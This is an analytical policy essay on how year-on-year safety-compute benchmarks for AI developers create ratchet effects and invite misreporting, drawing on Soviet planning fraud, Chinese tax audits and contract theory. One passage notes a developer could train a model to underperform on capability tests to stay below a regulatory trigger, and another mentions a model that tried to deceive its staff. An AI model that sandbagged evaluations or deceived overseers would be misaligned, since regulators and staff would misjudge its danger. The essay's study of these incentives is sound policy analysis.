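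A developer that can cheat easily does as much real work as one that finds cheating hard, because every point earns the same reward and a false point therefore doesn't replace a real one. Under a fixed pass mark, false points do replace real ones. If a developer faces a pass mark of 11% and a stiff fine, and needs 5 points to pass, its best option is 1 real point and 4 false ones. Without false reporting, all 5 would have been real. Harrison reasons similarly about Soviet managers, who had to divide limited resources between production and deception. In his account, some lying always makes the plan easier to meet, and a higher plan increases both production and lying.

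### How much weight to give the report

If the regulator knows that four fifths of any reported increase is false, it should pay much less for each reported point. Suppose a real point is worth b to the public and the regulator pays w for each reported point. The developer adds points until the last one costs it w, and it adds four false points for every real one. At the margin, five reported points therefore cost 5w in effort and deliver one real point worth b. The regulator should stop raising the reward when 5w equals b, so that it pays a fifth of a real point's value for each reported point.

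This counts the developer's spending on deception as waste, which seems fair if the money goes on lawyers and on staff who rewrite project descriptions. By that standard, a fixed benchmark that paid the full b would be worse than no scheme, because the developer would spend 2.5b a year on 5 real points and 10b on faking 20 more, for safety work worth 5b. The pure year-on-year benchmark discourages so much faking that it yields a net gain of about 0.35b, so the ratchet does some good when faking is this cheap.

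However, a regulator can get that benefit without a ratchet. It can keep the benchmark fixed and cut the reward to a fifth, which is better by 0.5b. A moving benchmark with an adjustment rate of 0.4 would leave the same incentive, but only if the developer's discount rate were 10%.

The idea that payments should respond weakly to figures people can falsify comes from contract theory. In *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) studied two people who share the risk of an uncertain income, which its recipient can misstate at a cost. Under the best contract that leaves no reason to lie, the payment is the same for all low incomes. Above that range, it changes by less than one unit for each unit of reported income. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract overall may allow some falsification, because removing every reason to lie can mean giving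 up too much risk sharing. They studied insurance, not regulation, but a regulator faces the same choice, because a reward low enough to stop all false reporting might produce hardly any safety work.

Some evidence links stronger rewards to more lying. Harrison cites a 2009 survey of more than 3,000 firms by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers. Among firms whose senior executives had no performance pay, 6.6% reported accounting fraud in the past year. This rose to 10.5% where performance pay made up as much as half of their pay, and 15.5% where it made up more than half. Firms with more performance pay may differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that performance pay caused the fraud.

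### Soviet managers who lied up to the target

Soviet managers who reported output that did not exist generally claimed just enough to meet the plan or slightly exceed it. Harrison studied such cases in court and Communist Party records from 1943 to 1962. The average fraud was 25% of the plan in the court cases and 22% in the party investigations. In the 16 party cases that give the level of output a manager claimed, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. If false reporting had made these managers indifferent to next year's target, they would have claimed as much as they could get away with.

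Managers falsified their results up to the target and stopped there, even though exceeding the plan could earn them generous rewards and someone already inventing a fifth of it could easily invent a little more. Harrison attributes this to the ratchet effect that Berliner's emigrants described.

Sixteen cases is a small sample, and it includes only frauds that investigators discovered. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. A customer who was supposed to receive the missing goods had to be persuaded to keep quiet, and a factory claiming 130% of its plan would have attracted visitors. But this fits the model, which assumes that the risk and effort of lying grow with the size of the lie. On either explanation, the managers rationed false output much as they would have rationed real output.

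### Audits that catch some of the false points

Checks on China's corporate tax returns changed how companies cheated. Since 2008, Chinese companies have been able to pay tax at 15% instead of 25% if they spend enough on research and meet some other conditions. The spending threshold is 3% of sales for large companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that companies of each size clustered just above their own threshold and not at the other two.

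To get the lower rate, a company had to go through a special audit. The tax authorities also kept invoices from its suppliers, which made it hard to invent spending. It was much easier to relabel real administrative spending, such as salaries and travel, as research. Among large companies, other administrative costs dropped at the threshold by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Some of that drop could reflect more careful bookkeeping or a real shift of money into research. Chen and colleagues combined this evidence with a model of how companies choose between research and relabelling, and estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled.

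So almost a quarter of the figure was still false even after a special audit, though the rest was true. An auditor of AI developers could expect a similar result, because records from cloud suppliers would make it hard to invent chip-hours, and a developer under pressure would relabel real ones instead.

The Chinese thresholds were fixed, so a company that relabelled spending to reach 3% didn't face a 3.5% threshold the next year. To see how an audit interacts with a ratchet, suppose an auditor checks the developer from the earlier example, which can fake points at a quarter of the cost of real ones. The auditor finds one false point in ten, lets the report stand, and fines the developer b for each one it finds. Each false point then costs the developer an extra 0.1b on average.

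Under a fixed benchmark, the fine only reduces faking from 20 points to 18. Under a pure year-on-year benchmark, a false point was worth only 0.09b before the fine, so the developer stops faking. It still does only 0.45 extra points of real work, because the fine doesn't restore the reward for real work. An official would see honest reports of tiny improvements and could easily conclude that the developer was unable to improve much more.

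Most audits also have a margin within which they can't distinguish a false figure from an honest mistake. If the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for meant six points of safety share, and the regulator required one more point every year, a developer could comply for six years without any extra safety work. It would have good reason to ration the false points, as Soviet managers rationed gains in output, because overstating its share by all six in the first year would raise the minimum at once and leave nothing in reserve.

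Someone must also be willing to act on an audit's findings. In four out of five of the frauds that Soviet party investigators confirmed, the manager moved to another post or received a lighter penalty, and prosecution was considered in only one case out of seven. Regional party leaders often knew about the fraud and protected the manager, because their own records depended on the same figures. A minister who has announced a successful AI safety scheme will be reluctant to hear that a leading developer met its target by relabelling.

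### Moving work from one year to another

A developer can also falsify each year's figure while keeping the total over several years accurate. Suppose its true safety share is 8% this year, because of one large project, and will be 4% next year. If its records show two percentage points of this year's safety work as done next year, it can report 6% in both years.

In Weitzman's model, smoothing the reported figures hardly matters. If a developer's true figures are 8%, 4% and 6%, and the first benchmark is 6%, reporting honestly gains it 2b in the first year, loses it 4b in the second against a benchmark of 8%, and gains it 2b in the third against a benchmark of 4%. At a discount rate of 10%, these almost cancel out. Smoothing benefits the developer when it loses more for each point below the benchmark than it gains for each point above. If it loses 2b for each point below, the honest developer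 ends up 3.6b worse off than one that reported 6% every year.

A tank factory in the Urals used the same method in 1943 to hide a shortage rather than a surplus. According to Harrison, the factory reported on 31 August that it had met its August plan, which it completed on 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to finish, but it reported completing 100.3%. It then reported no output for the first two weeks of October because it was still building September's tanks. The factory won third prize in a national competition, and its workers began to grumble because they knew it hadn't earned one.

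Listed companies face a similar comparison every year, because investors look at whether profits rose or fell. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found unusually few small decreases in companies' annual profits and unusually many small increases, as if companies about to fall slightly short of last year's profit had found a way to exceed it. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of this pattern comes from manipulation. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) cite a survey in which 99.4% of finance chiefs unsurprisingly believed that at least some companies manage their earnings. Even if manipulation explains all of it, the pattern shows only that companies want to beat last year's figure, not that they hold down good results to make next year's comparison easier.

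Compute is harder to move between years than profit, because a log records when each job ran. The developer would instead have to classify work differently each year, counting mixed projects as capability research in the good year and as safety research in the lean one. Growth is another obstacle, because if total research compute quadruples, the two points the developer holds back this year amount to only half a point next year, and it can report 6% and then 4.5%.

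The objection is still strongest when a developer can hide a good year. A developer that can leave a one-year safety project out of its figures has no reason to cancel the project to avoid raising a benchmark that never falls. Understating safety work is also much easier than overstating it, because few auditors look for understatement and a developer can call it caution.

However, the hidden project earns nothing under the scheme, so the developer will run only the projects it wanted to run anyway. Understating protects the 6% in the running example but does not recover the lost 5 points.

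### Publishing nothing

A developer that expects its first published figure to become its minimum can decline to publish one. This is safer than publishing a false figure, because an auditor could find the error.

Economists have a well-known reason to think this won't last. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that people who can withhold information but cannot lie about it will end up revealing it. Suppose five developers have safety shares of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and none of them publishes. Outsiders who know only the range will assume that each has about 6%. The developers at 8% and 10% will look better if they publish, so they do. Outsiders will then assume that the other three average 4%, so the developer at 6% publishes too. The developer at 4% does the same, which lets everyone work out that the last one is at 2%.

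The argument depends on disclosure that outsiders can verify. If nobody can check the figures, the developer at 2% can also claim 10%, so the claim proves nothing. The developer that really is at 10% gains nothing by publishing, and the argument fails at its first step.

A ratchet can stop the unravelling even when an auditor confirms every figure. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that looking better is always an advantage, and a ratchet reduces that advantage. The developer at 10% would look four points better to outsiders if it published. Against a fixed standard, that is worth 4b every year. If outsiders expect 10% from then on, it is worth 4b only once, equivalent to about 0.36b a year at a discount rate of 10%. Publishing also shows rivals something about how the company uses its chips. If that harms the company by more than 0.36b a year, it will keep quiet, and the developers with lower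 shares can keep quiet too.

Among the leading developers, only Anthropic has published a safety share of its research compute. The others' silence fits this account, but there are simpler explanations. Their shares may be low, or no auditor could have confirmed a high one. If a law required every developer to report its share, developers would have to choose between honest and false figures.

### Which premises fail

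The worry about year-on-year benchmarks rests on four premises: someone rewards the figure, this year's figure raises next year's benchmark, the developer foresees this and cares, and the figure tracks real work. Weak verification directly undermines only the last premise, although the others sometimes fail too.

| Case | Premises that fail | Extra real safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Free false reports, sceptical regulator | The figure doesn't track work, so nobody rewards it or bases a benchmark on it | None under any benchmark |
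| Free false reports, trusting regulator | The figure doesn't track work | None, and possible harm if the regulator bases real demands on it |
| Costly false reports | The figure tracks work only in part | 5 points if fixed, 0.45 if year-on-year |
| Audit with adequate fines | None | 5 points if fixed, 0.45 if year-on-year |
| Hidden good years | The best results don't raise the benchmark | None from the hidden work, which the developer would have done anyway |
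| Silence | There is no figure to reward or to build on | None |

The historical cases fall short of a full ratchet in different ways. In the Great Leap Forward, the figures didn't reflect the work done, and officials either failed to foresee the higher levies or cared more about keeping their posts. China's research tax cut had no ratchet because the thresholds didn't depend on a company's own results. Companies' annual profits meet the first premise and, at least partly, the last, but Burgstahler and Dichev's evidence doesn't show whether they meet the other two. The Soviet frauds come closest to a full ratchet with bad data, since managers were rewarded on the figure, expected it to raise the next plan and produced most of what they reported.

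The objection therefore holds only where the benchmark is useless. If developers can report what they like, the benchmark won't make them hold back on safety work, but it won't make them do more of it either. AI developers are probably close to that point today, because their figures aren't audited and they have a great deal of freedom in how they classify their research, so for now a year-on-year benchmark would distort their reports more than their work.

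Better audits would give developers a reason to do real work to meet the benchmark, but also a reason to hold some of it back. If an official introduced strict audits into an existing year-on-year scheme, the first result would also be misleading. In the example, the developer's reported improvement would fall from 2.3 points to 0.45, although it was doing the same amount of safety work as before.

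## Benchmark designs that weaken the ratchet

A regulator can weaken the ratchet by basing next year's standard on something other than the developer's own result this year. This may not help if nobody can check the figures, because any change that rewards real safety work more also rewards false reports more. In the version of the running example where faking is easy, replacing a pure year-on-year benchmark with a fixed one raises the developer's extra real work from 0.45 to 5 points and its false points from 1.8 to 20.

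A good design therefore has to cut the link between a developer's current performance and the standard it must meet later, and keep working when audits are weak.

### Fixed paths and carry-over rules

The simplest design announces several years of benchmarks at once, say 7% in 2027, rising one percentage point a year to 11% in 2031. Nothing a developer does before 2031 can change that path, so the developer keeps its full incentive to exceed the benchmarks. But if the regulator starts the next path from the developer's share in 2031, that year becomes a baseline year announced in advance, and the developer has a strong reason to do less safety work in it. Starting from the average of all five years is better, though a higher share in any of those years then raises the next path a little.

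British utility regulators used carry-over rules to deal with the same problem. In the earlier example, a company that discovered a saving in the last year of a price cap did better by waiting for the next cap. Under a rule that lets it keep each saving for five years, the company gains more by acting at once (£4.2 million) than by waiting a year (£3.8 million).

With a five-year carry-over for a safety share, an improvement would enter the developer's benchmark only after five years. The table shows how much extra real work the developer in the example would do at a discount rate of 10%.

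| How the developer's results affect later benchmarks | Extra points of safety share |
|---|---|
| Last year's share is the benchmark | 0.45 |
| Five-year path, and the next path starts from the five-year average | 2.4 in the first year, falling to 1.2 in the fifth |
| Each result enters the benchmark after five years | 1.9 |
| The regulator ignores past results | 5 |

The carry-over rule removes the reason to time improvements, but it only delays the loss. Even a ten-year carry-over would produce just 3.1 extra points. The rule also gives auditors more work than a fixed path does, because they have to compare figures from years apart and check that the developer classified its work the same way throughout.

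Regulators hesitate to fix a path for long partly because they expect to learn more about what works. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates what they would lose by committing early. In the model, a regulator divides one lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long progress is delayed. It must choose constant shares before it knows how safety research works, and Gan tries 13 possibilities for how it might work.

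In the ten scenarios where safety research doesn't make models more capable, committing early raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with choosing among the same options with full knowledge. Where safety research does improve capabilities, the increase can reach 5.9 points in the main case, because such research delays progress less, so the regulator could have chosen more of it.

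Gan assumes that the regulator can see and enforce the split of compute and that the lab has no aims of its own, so neither a ratchet effect nor cheating is possible in the model. The result answers only the objection that a regulator who commits early gives up too much by not waiting to learn.

The same model is a reason to doubt that a safety share should always rise. If the compute for safety is taken from customers, a constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the assumed probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The best twelve-step schedule Gan found takes as much from customers and lowers it to 51.0%. That schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety and falls to 5% by the time capabilities are halfway to the model's endpoint, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. A rule that a developer must at least match last year's share would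 forbid it.

### Comparing developers with each other

In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed setting each regulated company's price from the average costs of similar companies, which he called yardstick competition. A company that cuts its costs doesn't lower its own price, so it keeps the whole saving. A safety benchmark could work the same way if each developer's standard were the average of its rivals' shares. In theory, this design passes the first test completely, and the developer adds all 5 points.

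Five similar developers, however, would all reach 11%, and none would beat the others. Each would spend 2.5b a year on extra safety work, where b is the reward for one point, and earn nothing for it. If they agreed to stay at 6%, each would save the 2.5b. A developer that broke the agreement could gain 2.5b in the first year, but the others would see this in the next set of published shares and stop holding back. Five companies can keep such an agreement much more easily than fifty.

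A single rival can also easily distort an average of four. If one developer goes from 4% to 12%, the standard for each of the others rises by two points, whether or not the increase is real. An honest developer would then face a higher standard because a rival relabelled, which gives it a reason to start relabelling too. So peer benchmarks do badly on the second test.

Differences between the developers make this worse. Google DeepMind belongs to a company with a huge business outside AI, while Anthropic sells little except its models. Shleifer suggested adjusting the standard for differences that a regulator can measure, but five companies are too few to estimate such adjustments reliably. He also saw that the regulator must be willing to let a company fail if it does much worse than its peers. A government seems unlikely to do that to a leading AI developer over its safety share.

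Even a regulator that doesn't use a formula will compare developers, and the economists Margaret Meyer and John Vickers showed in 1997 that such comparisons can weaken or strengthen a ratchet effect. If the cost of safety work depends mainly on methods that every developer shares, the regulator can learn most of what it wants to know from rivals' results, so a developer reveals little by having a good year. The ratchet effect is stronger if the developers have only luck in common, such as a shortage of chips. Comparing them then removes the luck from the figures and shows more clearly which developer could do more, so that developer has more reason to hold back than if the regulator looked at it alone.

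### Letting developers choose their own target

The Soviet bonus reform that Weitzman analysed in 1976 let each enterprise choose its own target from a menu. A higher target brought a larger bonus, but falling short of the target reduced the bonus by more than exceeding it by the same amount would have raised it.

An AI version might start from a safety share of 6%. The developer pledges a share for the coming year and earns $10 million for each point of the pledge above 6%. It earns another $6 million for each point by which its actual share exceeds the pledge, and loses $16 million for each point by which it falls short. The table gives the developer's reward in millions of dollars.

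| | Result 7% | Result 9% | Result 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge 7% | 10 | 22 | 34 |
| Pledge 9% | −2 | 30 | 42 |
| Pledge 11% | −14 | 18 | 50 |

A developer that expects to reach 9% does best by pledging 9%, and pledging the expected result is also best in the other columns. If the developer isn't sure what it will reach, it raises its pledge until its chance of falling short is (10 − 6)/(16 − 6), or 40%. A regulator who wanted pledges that were more likely to be met could lower the $10 million towards $6 million.

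Under the menu, developers reveal what they can do, which is the information a regulator needs to tighten the terms. Suppose next year's starting point is this year's pledge. A developer that pledges 7% instead of 9% and still reaches 9% loses $8 million this year, but its lower starting point is worth $20 million next year. If the starting point instead follows results, Weitzman's formula applies and each $10 million is worth about $0.9 million. A menu therefore prevents the ratchet effect only if the regulator fixes the starting point for years, as the Soviet reform was meant to do, and most of the benefit then comes from the fixed starting point.

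Ofgem, the British energy regulator, used a menu of this kind for local electricity networks from 2005. A company whose spending forecast matched the estimate of Ofgem's consultants kept 40% of any money it saved, while one that forecast 40% more kept only 20%. The consultants' estimate gave the menu a starting point that didn't depend entirely on what the company said. Ofgem dropped the menu from the price controls that began in 2021. An AI regulator would struggle to find a similar starting point, since no consultant can yet say what a developer's safety share ought to be.

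A menu also doesn't ensure that a developer reports its final figure truthfully, because it rewards the developer for pledging whatever figure it will report. If faking results is easy, the developer from the running example will pledge 31%, report 31%, and actually reach 11%.

### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that every leading company devote the same minimum share of its compute to safety research, starting at perhaps 5% and rising to about 25%. Another rule would reserve 70% for serving outside customers, which would leave 5% for making models more capable once the safety minimum reached 25%. That would be a large change, since paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to Gan.

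To count compute toward the safety floor, a company would have to publish the results of everything it ran on that compute, along with nearly all the code, or else donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. If it used the compute for capability research, it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would therefore mainly have to check that the work had been published, which is much easier than judging whether each project was really about safety.

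This deals well with the most tempting kind of relabelling. It does less to prevent useless work, because a developer could fill its quota by repeating tests whose results it already knew. But this work would still use real chips, so a false point would cost about as much as a real one instead of a quarter as much. In the earlier example, that would raise the real part of a reported increase from 20% to 50%. Outsiders could also read the results and complain about useless work.

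Publication could make safety research less useful, however. The research is often most useful when it tests the company's newest models and production code, which the company won't want rivals to see, so the company might run its published experiments on older systems and learn less from them. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and ask auditors for further exceptions. Each exception brings back some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. Another drawback, at the national level, is that Chinese developers could read the results too. The group proposes starting at 5% because little would be lost even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

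A common floor mostly avoids the ratchet, because a developer that devotes 30% of its compute to safety doesn't raise its own minimum above anyone else's. But officials would raise the floor from 5% to 25% after seeing how the early version worked, and with so few developers, each could affect the results officials saw. A company that opposed a 25% floor could publish dull work and hope officials concluded that the policy had failed. Announcing the increases in advance would remove that incentive, but officials would lose the chance to fix the publication rules before the floor rose.

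### Where to put a minimum

Even a fixed minimum can backfire if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for customers. In the model, both companies can make the product safer, and they share the revenue that safety brings in. Each company's safety costs rise with the square of the amount of safety work it does.

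In a simple case with equal shares of revenue, each company contributes 0.25 units of safety, and the product reaches 0.5. Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.4, which is less than the product's current safety. The developer can now contribute nothing and let the specialist do all the work needed to comply. The developer's profit rises slightly, from 0.19 to 0.20, and the product's safety falls to 0.4.

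If the regulator instead requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Each company gets only half of the revenue that its safety work earns, so without a rule both do too little. With the minimum in place, each can rely on the other to do more.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. The model has one AI provider and several companies that bargain with it over fees and compete to sell products based on its system. In this model, a safety minimum for either the provider or these companies never reduces total safety investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the earlier result to simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining.

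Both models support putting at least part of the requirement on the developer. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little without a rule because its customers don't pay it for all the benefits of its investment. In a numerical example from Laufer and colleagues, a minimum on the developer alone raises safety slightly, and minimums on both sides work better.

These papers are much less informative about how a safety share would work over several years, because the companies they model face a minimum only once and so have no later standard to keep low. Both papers also assume that the regulator can enforce a level of safety, whereas a compute floor can enforce only an amount of effort. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for proposing a compute floor.

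### Tying the share to capability

The 25% safety share that ptd calls for depends on what models can do, and it would keep rising as they improved beyond a score of 205 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the record score at 174 in November 2026.

The reasoning behind 205 is rough, as the post admits. It compares the $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster with the $3 billion to $6 billion cost of a 2026 hack that it considers the most damaging AI attack so far. The best public model at the time scored 169. The post assumes that danger doubles with every five points, so the 36 points from 169 to 205 amount to about seven doublings, enough to turn a $5 billion disaster into a $700 billion one. Neither the five-point rule nor the choice of disasters is well supported. The post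 defends the number mainly as a modest demand that companies might accept.

The approach to avoiding the ratchet is better than the arithmetic behind it. A developer faces the same 25% requirement at 205 whether its safety share was 2% or 20% the year before, so it has no reason to hold back on safety work. Outsiders can also test a public model's capabilities more easily than they can audit a company's compute.

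The incentive to hold back moves to the capability score. A developer close to 205 might delay a stronger model, which would please people who want AI to slow down. It might also train the model to do badly on the tests, which would be worse than having no trigger, because officials would think the model less dangerous than it was. The AI Futures Project, which wants to adjust its own compute minimums by capability, thinks auditors could catch this by giving models extra training on the tested tasks and having AI systems review the company's research. Auditors would also have to test unreleased models, or the company could keep its best one for internal use and stay below the trigger.

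Whatever the trigger, someone still has to verify the 25%. The post could borrow the publication rule for that.

### Disclosure without a target

A government could also require developers to publish their safety shares without setting a benchmark. Anthropic already publishes its compute split to give the public a view of what happens inside AI companies. With no reward or fine at stake, a developer has less reason to relabel its work, so its figures may stay more informative than they would under a benchmark.

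Such a rule would produce little extra safety work by itself. The developer in the example would stay near 6% unless publicity pushed it higher, and publicity can create an informal year-on-year benchmark. Still, a few years of figures collected with little at stake would show how much safety shares vary from month to month and how often auditors disagree about classification. Regulators need to know both before they tie money to a one-point change.

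In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues also start with transparency. They would then define the point at which automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous, and only after that offer companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research. They want any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs. A year-on-year benchmark fails that condition because a lab that was at 12% must match 12% to pass, while a lab that was at 2% needs only 2%.

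A regulator that wanted early disclosure could promise never to use the figures as anyone's baseline, but developers might not believe it. They would have less to fear if the government said from the start that any later requirement would be the same minimum for every developer, because their own past figures would then hardly affect what they had to meet.

### Judging the risk itself

The AI Futures Project regards compute shares as an imperfect proxy for the real goal of lowering the risk from frontier AI. Its preferred rule would limit each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps to 1% a month on average. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the regulator would combine their estimates. Even that limit is very loose, since three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together have a 40% chance of causing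 such a catastrophe within 17 months.

The advantage is that a company gets credit for anything that makes it safer, including steps that may not change its safety share, such as withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its staff or choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily. The group also objects that constant compute shares slow progress most while AI is still fairly weak. It would rather have the extra time later, when more capable AI could help with safety research. This conflicts with Gan's schedule, which puts most safety compute early. In Gan's main case, a month of safety work is equally productive throughout. If stronger AI makes that work much more productive, the argument for Gan's schedule is weaker.

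A fixed risk limit passes the first test, provided that the regulator doesn't lower it for a company that turns out to be safer than required. It does much worse on the second. An auditor can count chip-hours, but assessors would have to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, while companies pressed them for a lower estimate. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and adds that a government could use such subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

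The group also worries that a monthly limit would do little for long-term safety research, because a project that might produce useful results in three years hardly changes this month's risk. A published compute floor would at least reserve some chips for that research, so there is a case for using both the limit and the floor.
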